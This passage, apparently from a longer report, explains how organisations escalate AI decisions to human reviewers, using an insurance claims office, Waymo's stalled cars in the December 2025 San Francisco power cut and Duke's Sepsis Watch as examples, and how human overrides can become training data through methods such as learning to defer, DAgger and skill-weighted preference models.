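Planting errors is also meant to keep reviewers alert. In a 2007 follow-up to their work on rare targets, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people catch more of the rare ones afterwards. But more suspicious reviewers also make more mistaken overrides. In the earlier calculation, planting 16 errors among each reviewer's 500 files would double the share of wrong decisions she sees, from 3 to 6 per cent. If she lowered her threshold to match, the office would catch about 35 more real errors a day and make about 51 more mistaken overrides. That is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least one and a half times as much harm as a mistaken override.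 Planting errors would help more if reviewers were missing errors mainly because they had stopped opening the files.

Random audits measure detection slowly, but they can find errors that nobody would think to plant. The auditor should decide each case before seeing what the system and the reviewer decided, because the mammogram experiment shows that a suggested answer can strongly influence even an expert. Audits can also reveal patterns that don't appear in any single file, such as a preference for men.

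*Rotation* and breaks have old but indirect support. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people watching a clock-like dial for rare double jumps of its hand missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. Moving reviewers to another task before they tire costs little, so an office could reasonably try it without waiting for better evidence. *Practice without the system* follows from the studies of doctors and pilots, but neither tested whether practice restores the lost skill. If the claims office tries it, reviewers should decide some whole claims from the original documents, since the pilots' weakness was in thinking rather than in handling the controls.

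None of these measures provides the 84 additional reviewers the claims office needs. Its 20 reviewers can check 1,920 files a day at five minutes per file, about a fifth of the total. If the office picked those files at random, they would contain only about 58 of the 300 errors, so the reviewers would miss most errors even if they never made a mistake. The number of errors they can catch therefore depends on which files they receive.

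## How cases are escalated to people

A claim can reach a reviewer because the system defers it, a colleague passes it on, or the customer appeals. These routes reveal different errors, but all three take up the same 20 people's time.

### When the system should hand over a case

Let *q* be the probability that the system's decision on a case is wrong, and *r* the probability that a reviewer would get the same case wrong. *L* is the harm that a wrong decision does, and *k* is the cost of a review. If the system decides, the expected harm is *qL*. If a reviewer decides, it is *rL*, and the office also pays *k*. The system should therefore defer when

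*qL* > *rL* + *k*,

which rearranges to

*q* > *r* + *k*/*L*.

Suppose five minutes of a reviewer's time costs £2.50 and reviewers get 5 per cent of cases wrong. If a wrong decision does £50 of harm, the system should defer any case that it is more than 10 per cent likely to get wrong. The threshold falls to 5.5 per cent if the harm is £500 and rises to 30 per cent if it is £10.

Even if reviews cost nothing, the office should not defer every case. The system gets 3 per cent of its decisions wrong, which is 300 errors a day. Reviewers with a 5 per cent error rate would make 500 if they decided every case. Deferral helps only because the system is much worse at some cases than at others, and the office can partly predict which.

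### Learning where people are reliable

Many systems ignore *r* and defer whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level. This can send people the wrong cases. Suppose the claims office has two kinds of difficult claim:

| Type of claim | System wrong | Reviewers wrong | Errors avoided per 100 cases deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred invoices | 20% | 18% | 2 |
| Storm damage to roofs | 12% | 2% | 10 |

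A confidence threshold sends the blurred invoices to reviewers first, although the reviewers can hardly read them either. The office would make better use of its reviewers by sending them the roof cases instead.

*Learning to defer* means training a system to consider people's strengths when it chooses which cases to pass to them. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed it in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). They trained a model and its deferral rule together, using records of a human decision-maker's past decisions. The model could then keep cases on which the human tended to be wrong or biased, even if it was unsure of them. In their experiments, this made the combined decisions of model and human more accurate or fairer, even when the human was inconsistent or biased.

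Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag turned the problem into ordinary classification in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). A model that chooses between "pay" and "refuse" gets a third option, "defer". Each training case comes with the right answer and the reviewer's answer. Training always rewards the model for choosing the right answer, and rewards "defer" only when the reviewer was right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that with enough data and a flexible enough model, this training leads to the best possible division of cases between the model and the reviewer.

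The method needs cases for which the claims office knows both the right answer and what a reviewer would have said. To get them, the office would have to give reviewers some claims that the system normally decides alone, then have someone audit the answers.

Recent work tries to relax the assumption that people are always available and equally reliable. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) reports that most studies pair one model with one human and learn the rule for assigning cases in advance from past decisions. Its method instead learns what each person or model is good at as work proceeds, and limits how much work each is given. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts whose reliability changes, as it did in Anthropic's experiment, where testers caught far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. A rule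 trained on alert reviewers would send too many cases to tired ones.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists unclear accountability among the risks when a model and a human share a decision, along with error rates that differ between groups of people.

A system can also hand over a decision by making no recommendation. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested this in an online experiment where each participant made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants. They randomly varied the algorithm that gave advice. The best algorithm assumed that people follow advice only when they are unsure, and its users made better decisions than people without advice or the best algorithm alone. An office should therefore find out when its reviewers follow recommendations before it decides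 when to give them.

### Errors the system is sure about

A confidence threshold relies on the system's own estimate of *q*, so it misses cases where that estimate is badly wrong. In the burst-pipe claim, the misread date made refusal look obviously correct, so the model would have been almost certain of it. A common way to measure a language model's confidence is to ask it the same question repeatedly and count how often it gives the same answer. That would not have caught the error either, because the model would have refused the claim each time it used the misread date.

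Suppose the system defers the 1,500 decisions it is least sure of, and these contain 70 per cent of the day's errors. The other 90 errors are among the 8,500 decisions that nobody reviews. Such errors occur even when the confidence scores are accurate, because a system that is rightly 99 per cent sure of each of 8,500 decisions still gets 85 of them wrong. Raising the threshold sends some of these errors to reviewers, but others will get through unless the system defers every decision.

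The people who set the threshold can also miss confident errors. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns how far to trust its confidence scores while it is in use. It learns whether an answer was right only if it defers the case to an expert. Suppose answers at a certain confidence level are right 80 per cent of the time. There is about a one in three chance that the first five the experts check are all correct. A system that treated such answers as always right on this evidence could stop deferring these cases, and would then get no feedback to correct its mistake.

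Their algorithm guards against this by using the lowest accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the evidence. For a run of 50,000 queries, their formula gives an accuracy of only 7 per cent after five correct answers out of five, and 88 per cent after 100 out of 100. The system therefore keeps deferring until it has enough evidence. But the method assumes that accuracy at each confidence level stays the same, so a later fault in reading dates could still go unnoticed.

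The claims office needs some checks that do not depend on the system's confidence. Its reviewers can check 1,920 cases a day, so after the 1,500 deferred cases they have time for 420 more. If they picked these at random from the other 8,500, they would find only four or five errors a day, but about 89 over 20 working days. That is enough to estimate how many confident errors the system makes and to notice if many have the same cause.

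### Why queues grow before reviewers run out of time

Deferral makes the reviewers' work more productive because one in seven of the 1,500 deferred cases is wrong, compared with one in 33 of all decisions. If the deferred cases are no harder to judge than the rest, the earlier calculation of Ruth's best threshold implies that reviewers would catch about 70 per cent of the errors in them, rather than the 44 per cent they would catch if they reviewed every decision. They would correct 147 errors and make about 31 mistaken overrides. That would leave 184 errors, including the 90 in decisions that were not deferred.

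Checking 1,500 cases takes the reviewers 78 per cent of an eight-hour day. If they spend two of those hours on breaks and other work, they can check only 1,440, and the backlog grows by 60 cases a day even when nothing goes wrong.

Suppose the reviewers do have all eight hours, and a faulty scanner makes many invoices hard to read. Deferrals double to 3,000 a day, so the backlog grows by 1,080 cases each day. After five days, 5,400 cases are waiting, and a new one takes almost three working days to reach a reviewer. Once someone repairs the scanner, the reviewers can handle only 420 old cases a day on top of the 1,500 new ones, so they need nearly 13 more days to catch up.

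Delays rise steeply even before the work exceeds capacity, because cases arrive unevenly and a reviewer can't use her idle time on cases that haven't arrived yet. Suppose a reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour. If routine cases take up 80 per cent of her time, she has room for 2.4 extra cases an hour, so a sudden burst of 12 takes her five hours to clear. At 95 per cent, the same burst takes her 20 hours.

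If cases arrive at random and take varying times that average five minutes, a standard result in queueing theory puts the average wait for one supervisor at

5*u* / (1 − *u*) minutes,

where *u* is the share of her time that is busy. The formula for 20 reviewers with a shared queue is longer, but their waits are much shorter, because each case goes to whoever is free first:

| Share of time busy | Average wait for one supervisor | Average wait for 20 reviewers sharing a queue |
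|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 minutes | 19 seconds |
| 90% | 45 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 95% | 95 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| 99% | 8 hours | 24 minutes |

This is a problem for escalation, which usually moves cases from many people to a few. Cases sent to a fraud specialist who is busy 95 per cent of the time wait an hour and a half on average, even though her office may look efficient. The table applies to cases that arrive independently. If one fault produces them all, the waits can be far longer.

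The deferral rule should change as queues grow, because the drawbacks of a review then include the wait. Saketos and colleagues model this with a penalty of *w* per period for every waiting case. If experts finish a case in each short period with probability *μ* and no more cases arrive, clearing a queue of *b* cases incurs an expected total penalty of *wb*(*b* + 1)/(2*μ*). Adding one more case therefore raises the total by *w*(*b* + 1)/*μ*, which grows with the number of cases ahead of it.

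If each day's delay in the claims office does £2 of harm, a new deferral costs about £5.60 in delay when 5,400 cases are waiting, plus £2.50 for the review. For a decision that could do £50 of harm, the system should then defer only if the decision is more than 21 per cent likely to be wrong, compared with 10 per cent when no cases are waiting.

Sending fewer cases to people keeps the queue manageable but lets more errors through. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, the system's answer goes out without review when the queue is full. A designer can instead have the system wait until a person answers.

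### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Driverless taxis in San Francisco showed what can go wrong with that second choice. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. The taxi company Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer.

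Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm requests rose far above normal, remote workers took longer to answer, and some cars stood still at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm.

The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area that day. After more than 96 per cent of them, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the others by hand. Waymo notes that heavy traffic and other drivers caused some of the stops, so they don't all count as failures of the confirmation system.

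As a result, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, in its summary of a city hearing. SFCTA also wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is probably the number of stops, not cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. It had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and said they had worked in smaller power cuts. Waiting is a safe default for one uncertain car on a quiet street, but many cars waiting at once block the road for each other and everybody else.

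The order in which staff answer requests also matters. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, staff may have to free one car before another can move, which is hard if the company handles each car separately.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, told the city hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, as Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo also told the hearing that it had created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

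Marking a blackout gives each car information that should lower *q* in the deferral rule, and it keeps unnecessary requests out of the queue. But it also removes a human check from every crossing in the region. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often remote workers used to tell a car not to go.

The public can't calculate whether driverless-car companies have enough remote staff to handle requests for help, because the companies don't disclose how often those staff step in. Seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote staff, but none gave that figure, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers are on duty for 3,000 cars. If each request took a minute, they could answer at most 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per car per hour. That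 might be enough on a normal evening, but far too few if every car reached an unlit traffic light at once.

A solution for one common cause may not help with the next. Telling cars which lights have lost power, for example, does not help them with floods. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

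### Nurses between the alert and the doctor

Some hospitals place a person between the system and the staff who would otherwise receive its alerts. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had previously sent staff automated warnings about patients who were getting worse, but these caused alarm fatigue without improving outcomes. In November 2018 it introduced Sepsis Watch, a model that estimates every hour how likely each emergency patient is to develop sepsis. Its alerts went instead to nurses on the hospital's rapid response team, who worked elsewhere in the building.

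Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, describe how staff divided the work. A nurse read each patient's record and could decide that the patient needed no further evaluation or should continue to be monitored. She had to phone the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge, about every patient who met the criteria for sepsis or was at high risk. Only the attending could confirm that a patient needed treatment, which emergency staff then ordered and gave. The nurse then checked that they had completed each step.

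The hospital also considered nurses' workload when setting the model's alert threshold. Its staff agreed that one nurse could ideally handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. On an average day, about seven patients were at high risk and another 14 met the criteria for sepsis, or less than one patient an hour. That left room for busy periods and the nurses' other duties.

For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed seven emergency physicians and eight of the nurses. The physicians said the calls got their attention more reliably than alerts on a screen but were disruptive, especially when they learned nothing new. One complained of getting a call an hour after every order for blood cultures, even though ordering that test meant the doctor was already considering infection. A nurse said it could take an hour or two to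 reach a doctor who was busy with an emergency.

The nurses had little power to insist. One told interviewers that if doctors were not worried about sepsis, "I don't disagree with them", because they had seen the patient and she had only seen a screen. This deference is reasonable when the doctor has information the nurse lacks, but it means that a doctor's mistaken dismissal would probably stand. Elish and Watkins found in *Repairing Innovation* that the nurses did much of the hidden work of making the system function, including managing the hierarchy between themselves and the doctors. According to Sandhu and colleagues, the nurses grouped several patients into one call, avoided calling during shift changes and mentioned details from the record to show that they had read it.

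It is less clear whether Sepsis Watch saved lives. Sendak and colleagues report no results for patients. Hao (2023) writes in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* that deaths fell dramatically, but bases this on anecdotal evidence from the hospital's managers and clinicians.

UCHealth, a hospital group in Colorado, gives its remote nurses somewhat more power. Each nurse watches up to 500 patients and investigates the alerts, many of which used to reach bedside staff as false alarms. If an alert needs action, the nurse can contact the patient's own team or directly activate a special sepsis team. AONL's *UC Health uses remote nurses to monitor AI-driven sepsis alerts* reports the hospital group's own estimate that the arrangement helps save 375 lives a year.

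A hospital doesn't always need an intermediary. At five hospitals using a different tool, TREWS, clinicians received the alerts directly and evaluated nearly 90 per cent of about 32,000. Smith, in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, reports that they confirmed 38 per cent as sepsis. When they confirmed an alert within three hours, patients got their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner than other sepsis patients with alerts. Doctors may have confirmed the clearest cases fastest, which could explain part of the difference. But the high response rate suggests that busy clinicians will answer alerts that are right often enough. An intermediary is more useful when most alerts are false, or when bedside staff can't keep watch.

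### Appeals

An appeal can catch an error that the system made with high confidence and that every employee missed, but only if someone has time to review the appeal.

Suppose 60 of the 90 unseen errors are wrong refusals and 30 are wrong payments. If a third of the wrongly refused customers appeal, the office learns of 20 wrong refusals but none of the wrong payments. Another 50 customers appeal against correct refusals, so there are 70 appeals a day. At half an hour each, these take 35 hours, which is all the time the reviewers had left after checking the 1,500 deferred cases. They now have no time for random checks, and because they are working at full capacity, the queue will keep getting longer.

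The office should therefore plan staffing for appeals and deferrals together. Making appeals harder would shorten the queue, but it would also discourage customers with valid claims, and the office would find fewer of the errors the AI made with high confidence.

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's hotline for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one member of staff spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The power cut caused both the cars' requests and the phone calls, so the hotline was slowest when the city most needed it. Unlike most people with a complaint, the mayor could contact a Waymo executive directly, and got through almost at once, as The Voice of San Francisco reported.

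### What a working route needs

Every escalated case needs a named person with authority to decide it. At Duke, the nurses first phoned a charge nurse, who was supposed to tell the nurse at the patient's bedside. The hospital soon had them call the bedside nurse directly about treatments that staff had already ordered, and began using a feature of the patient records that names the doctor responsible for each patient. In the claims office, a rota should show who decides today's cases and who takes over if that person is away, because a shared inbox called "escalations" would not name anyone.

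An escalation route also needs *a time limit*. California's rules for driverless cars have included two since April 2026, although the state is phasing in some of the new provisions. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. They must also direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of receiving an official electronic order, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The second limit is important because a company could answer a call promptly and still leave its car blocking emergency vehicles.

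While a case waits, the office needs a safe default. For the burst-pipe claim, it should hold the refusal letter. But holding the letter is only safe for a while, because the customer still has to pay the plumber. The office could automatically pay small claims that nobody has decided after two working days. But in the week of the scanner fault, the office would pay many unchecked claims under this rule, some of them invalid. A manager should get an alert when the default applies to more than a few cases a day, and decide whether to bring in more reviewers or change the rule.

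Finally, whoever raised the case should learn the outcome. Duke's team gave the nurses data on the programme's success, and the nurses were more positive about the programme than the doctors were. Several doctors asked for similar feedback, including cases of sepsis that they had missed and the model had detected. If Ruth sends a suspicious invoice to the fraud team and never hears back, she has less reason to send the next one. A customer who appeals should also learn what the reviewer decided and why, because the customer may be able to correct a remaining mistake.

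### Fewer requests for approval

Fewer cases need escalation when front-line reviewers can override decisions without approval. On the Monday described earlier, reviewers overrode 200 decisions. If each override needed ten minutes of a supervisor's time, approvals would take 33 hours, more than four supervisors could provide in a day. If 170 of the 200 involve small claims that reviewers can settle themselves, only 30 go to a supervisor. One supervisor can handle those in five hours, and the average wait is about 17 minutes.

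Duke made a similar change after the interviews. Nurses no longer had to call a doctor who had already clearly ruled out sepsis or begun treatment, which spared the doctors some of the calls they found least useful.

But if reviewers never report the cases they settle themselves, a recurring software error can go unnoticed. Suppose each of the 20 reviewers corrects one misread date on the same morning. A supervisor who had to approve all 20 corrections would probably notice the pattern. If each reviewer pays the claim and opens the next file, all of them may think they have seen an isolated mistake, and the software will go on misreading dates.

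Reviewers should therefore report these overrides without having to wait for a reply. Ruth could choose "wrong date" from a short list and add a few words, and software could alert the supervisor when such corrections jump from two a day to 20.

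## How overrides become training data

When several reviewers report a wrong date on the same morning, a supervisor can stop the letters. Developers can also use these reports to retrain the model, but only if the office has kept enough detail about each decision.

### What to record

A useful record covers the decisions that people accept as well as those they change. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), of the healthcare company Altitude, describe one for clinical AI in *Learning from Disagreement*. For the burst-pipe claim, with a line added for the reason, it would look like this:

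| Field | Burst-pipe claim |
|---|---|
| What the system saw | Policy begins 20 March, damage dated 4 March |
| What it proposed | Refuse the claim |
| How the person responded | Rejected the proposal |
| What she did instead | Paid £300 |
| Who she was, and which rules applied | Ruth, who may settle small claims alone |
| Why | Wrong date: the invoice means 3 April |
| What happened afterwards | An auditor agreed with the payment |

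An office may keep only the corrected file and lose the first line, which leaves developers unable to see what went wrong. But developers can do more harm by keeping that line and ignoring the reason. The model would then learn from this example to pay for damage that happened 16 days before the policy began. If misread dates cause 40 errors a day and reviewers catch half of them, the office collects 400 such examples in 20 working days. Developers need to repair the software that reads dates rather than the model that judges claims.

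Developers learn little from an acceptance unless they know how carefully the reviewer checked the decision. In the claims office, a decision is 97 per cent likely to be correct before review. If reviewers catch half of the errors and override 2 per cent of the correct decisions, a decision they accept is 98.4 per cent likely to be correct. If they accept everything, the figure stays at 97 per cent.

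A rejection is more informative, as long as the record includes what the person did instead. A doctor who rejects a drug might prescribe another one, refer the patient or do nothing, and each choice would teach the model something different. Singh and colleagues therefore suggest linking each rejection to the clinician's next action for the same patient.

A modification is considered the most informative response. Suppose the system proposes paying £300, but Ruth pays £340 because the system missed the tax on the invoice. Developers learn that £340 was better than £300 and that the system's proposal was close but too low.

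All of this assumes the person was right. At the rates above, only 150 of the day's 344 overrides are correct, so a model that copied them all would learn more mistakes than corrections.

### Learning from the situations a system gets into

*Imitation learning* trains a program to copy an expert's actions. It can fail badly when each action affects what the program faces next, because the expert's records include only situations an expert gets into.

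Suppose an AI agent learns to handle claims from the files of experienced staff. A complicated claim takes 200 steps, and the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each step while the situation resembles those in the files. Halfway through, it asks the customer for the wrong document. The staff never did that, so the files contain no example of how to recover. In the extreme case where every step after the first mistake also goes wrong, the agent makes about 19 mistakes per claim on average, compared with 0.2 if it recovered each time.

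Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) address this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a program has a chance *ε* of a mistake in the situations an expert meets, its expected number of mistakes over *T* steps can grow in proportion to *T*²*ε*. Doubling the length of the task could then quadruple the mistakes. Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the expert's answers in the situations that the learner itself reaches:

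1. The expert does the task, and the learner trains to copy her recorded actions.
2. The learner attempts the task and records every situation it reaches. In early rounds, the expert may control some of the steps.
3. The expert gives the action she would have taken in each of those situations.
4. Developers add her answers to all the earlier data and train the learner again on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then keep the version that does best in a separate test.

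After a few rounds, the data include the learner's typical mistakes and how to recover from them. Ross and colleagues proved that the expected number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to *T*, if an expert could recover from any single mistake within a few steps. The guarantee is much weaker for mistakes that nobody can repair, such as a large payment to a fraudster. In tests by Ross and colleagues, DAgger did better than earlier methods on two video games, a kart racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*

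Overrides share DAgger's main advantage, because they come from situations that the system's own decisions led to. But in DAgger an expert labels every situation the learner visits, while the claims office gets an expert's answer only when somebody checks the decision.

### Taking over from the machine

DAgger is also awkward for a human expert, who has to show the correct action while the learner is in control or while control switches between them at random. If the car responds late to the wheel, a driver may turn too far, and the learner will copy the exaggerated turn.

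In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let the human decide when to take over. She watches the learner drive, takes the wheel when she thinks the car is in danger, and keeps it until she hands it back. Only the stretches she drives become new training data. The researchers tested this method on a road where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles. In simulation, the learner improved faster and more steadily than with DAgger, measured by how often it hit something or left the road. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the learner had control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect the human drivers' responses had become worse because the car seemed slow to react.

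The driving system also used the takeovers to identify risky situations. It recorded how much its several neural networks disagreed each time the human stepped in. The average disagreement over the last quarter of the takeovers became the threshold above which a situation counted as risky. An office could similarly set a deferral threshold based on how uncertain its system was when reviewers overrode it. However, this would miss high-confidence errors like the burst-pipe refusal. The driving method also needs a person who can recognise danger and react quickly.

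Sometimes a reviewer can see that a decision is wrong without knowing the right one. *RLIF* (2023) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher reward. It treats each intervention as a penalty, so the program learns to avoid whatever led the reviewer to step in. The reviewer's actions don't need to be near-perfect, and developers don't need a separate measure of success.

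But the penalty depends on reviewers noticing the errors. If they catch 43 per cent, as in the earlier example, the other 57 per cent bring no penalty and look like good decisions.

### What robots have learned from corrections

Robotics provides the clearest evidence that machines can learn from human overrides. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained robot arms on tasks such as pushing a memory card into a computer. A person watched and took control when the robot got stuck. The robot learned from these corrections and from its own attempts, while image-recognition software classified each attempt as a success or failure.

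The robots succeeded 100 per cent of the time on every task, usually after one to two and a half hours of training. The researchers also trained robots with HG-DAgger, using the same number of attempts and a similar number of corrections. Those robots succeeded 29 per cent of the time with the memory card, 41 per cent with a car dashboard and 2 per cent with a timing belt. A robot that only copies corrections also copies their flaws, whereas reinforcement learning can favour the actions that led to success.

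Without corrections, success fell to 48 per cent for the memory card task and zero for the dashboard task, even with 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30. But a robot learned to flip an object in a pan perfectly without any corrections, so their value depends on the task. Luo and colleagues advise keeping corrections specific, because if a person repeatedly takes over for a long time and finishes the job, the learning program overestimates how promising the robot's situation was.

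More recent systems start from large models already trained on many tasks. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence describe one such system, a robot that makes espresso, folds laundry and assembles boxes. Training on the robot's own attempts and on expert corrections more than doubled its hourly output of espressos and varied laundry, and roughly halved its failures on those tasks. It succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on every task except varied laundry. For box assembly, each of two training rounds used 600 attempts that the robot made alone and 360 in which a human intervened.

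The robot also improved without corrections, increasing its hourly output of folded T-shirts and shorts by half. Amin and colleagues write that interventions disrupt the work, vary in quality, and help with large mistakes but not with subtler qualities such as speed. They still label every correction as a good action during training, which is reasonable only if the experts are nearly always right.

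In *Res-HIL* (2026), robots started with 20 demonstrations and then learned from human corrections. They reached success rates of 88 to 100 per cent on five tasks. Two tasks involved handling cables, and Luo and colleagues' 2024 method never succeeded at either.

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) take account of how consistent people are. Someone guiding a charger into a phone might always choose the same angle but approach from varying heights. Their system, *BEE*, learns how much corrections vary in each direction of movement, and keeps the robot close to the human's choice only where they vary little. It also stores the robot's original proposal next to the correction. An earlier method, RLT, overwrites the proposal. The researchers compared success rates after the same amount of practice:

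| Task | Before this training | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 58% | 100% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 22% | 85% |
| Aligning a cloth with a frame | 37% | 73% | 90% |
| Placing a bowl on a plate, in simulation | 28% | 77% | 90% |

With RLT, the robot got worse at plugging in the charger, and it needed about three times as much data to reach 97 per cent. The comparison shows that training on corrections can damage a skill a system already has, but it doesn't prove that overwriting the proposal caused the drop, because the two methods differ in several ways.

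Robot developers can usually see within a minute whether the plug is in the socket. A claims office may wait weeks to learn whether Ruth was right, and often never finds out, so it has to learn more from her choice itself.

### Overrides as preferences

A *preference pair* is a training record showing that a person preferred one action to another in a given situation. In the burst-pipe claim, Ruth preferred paying to refusing. Chatbot developers widely use such pairs, which they usually collect by asking people to compare two answers. Singh and colleagues argue that overrides can be more valuable than these comparisons because the person is an expert, the choice has real consequences, and the organisation can later observe the outcome.

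To learn from the pairs, they use a version of the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons. The probability that a person prefers her own action, *a*, to the recommendation, *r*, is

1 / (1 + exp(−*β*[*R*(*a*) − *R*(*r*)])).

Here *R* is the value of each action in that situation, and *β* measures how reliably the person chooses the better one. If the two actions are equally good, she is equally likely to choose either. If her action is better by one unit, she chooses it 65 per cent of the time when *β* is 0.6, and 88 per cent when *β* is 2. Training finds the values that make the recorded choices most probable. The part of the system that learns these values is called a *reward model*.

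An override doesn't always mean that the reward model is wrong. Singh and colleagues distinguish five types, each of which calls for a different change:

| Type | Example in the claims office | What developers should update |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | A customer told Ruth on the phone that a neighbour's leak caused the damage | The information that the system receives |
| Judgment | Ruth has the same facts as the system but reads the policy differently | The reward model |
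| Workflow | Ruth agrees that a surveyor should visit, but none is free this week | Nothing; they leave the record out |
| Protocol | An office rule sends every claim from a flooded street to a special team | The system's description of the office's rules |
| Capability | A new reviewer has never settled a subsidence claim and passes it to a specialist | The estimate of her skill, and perhaps the help she gets |

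The burst-pipe override doesn't fit any of these five types well. The closest is missing context, but the photographs were in the file and the system had misread the invoice. An office should probably add a sixth type for wrong data.

Clinicians don't sort their own overrides in this way, so Singh and colleagues propose software to infer the type of each override. It would use what the clinician did instead, her earlier overrides, any reason she gave, and what skilled colleagues do in similar cases. It might estimate a 60 per cent chance that an override reflects a lack of skill and a 40 per cent chance that it reflects a real disagreement. Training would then use both possibilities.

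### When the skilled are outnumbered

Singh and colleagues warn mainly about recommendations that are correct but difficult to carry out. For example, guidelines recommend drugs called SGLT2 inhibitors for certain patients with heart failure. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, and prescribes one. A nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on the drug may agree with the guideline but still refer the patient to a cardiologist.

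Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians override a drug recommendation because they lack the skill, and 15 skilled ones accept it. A model trained on a simple count of these responses learns to stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias*. The patients who most need the system's help then lose it, because they are the ones whose clinicians were least likely to think of the drug themselves.

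Their remedy is to let *β* rise with skill:

*β* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*κ*,

where *κ* is the clinician's skill at this kind of decision, from 0 to 1. With illustrative values of 0.2 for *β*₀ and 2 for *β*₁, a clinician with a skill of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.6, and one with a skill of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.0. The 35 overrides now add up to 21 and the 15 acceptances to 30, so the recommendation survives.

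This sum simplifies the likelihood, the quantity that training maximises. In the full method, each choice enters the likelihood through the Bradley-Terry formula, and the skill estimates change during training. The sum still shows how narrow the margin is. If five of the 15 acceptances came from less skilled clinicians who accept almost everything, the total in favour would fall from 30 to 23.

Singh and colleagues would base the initial weights on clinicians' credentials and experience, then alternate between two steps. They would rate each clinician by how well the current reward model predicts their choices, then retrain the model using those ratings as weights. This is circular, because a clinician who disagrees with the model when it is wrong gets a lower rating and so has less influence on the retraining. As a safeguard, they would test the finished model against patient outcomes not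 used in training. If the actions it scores highly are associated with worse outcomes, they would discard it and start again.

Job titles may also be a poor guide to whose overrides are reliable. Angelova and colleagues found that years of experience did not distinguish the better bail judges from the worse ones. An office that has audited its reviewers' overrides should use those results rather than job titles.

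Even accurate ratings can cause harm when skilled people share a mistake. Suppose 10 senior clinicians override a sound new recommendation out of habit, while 20 junior ones accept it. In a simple count, the recommendation wins by 20 to 10. With the same weights as before, the totals are 12 in favour and 20 against, and the model drops it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which they call *amplification bias*. They add that senior clinicians' unjustified habits towards patients from minorities could enter the model in the same way.

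The method remains a proposal. It grew out of work on a single platform, and Singh and colleagues were still validating its predictions when they published it in April 2026. The suppression problem follows from simple counting, so the argument for it doesn't depend on their solution. It is an open question whether software can reliably tell a lack of skill from a real disagreement.

### Agreement as a label

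Another approach looks for cases where nearly all experts would make the same decision, rather than rating experts individually. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, again with data from Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline. The county's model predicted placements in care, but screeners have a broader concern, because a child can be at risk in a family that needs help but not separation.

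Only one screener decides each call, so the researchers could not measure agreement directly. They estimated it in four steps:

1. They trained a model to predict what screeners decide.
2. They picked out the cases where it was at least 95 per cent sure of the decision.
3. They calculated how each of those predictions would change if one screener's past decisions counted slightly more. If one or a few screeners had too much influence, they removed the case, since the apparent agreement might be one person's habit.
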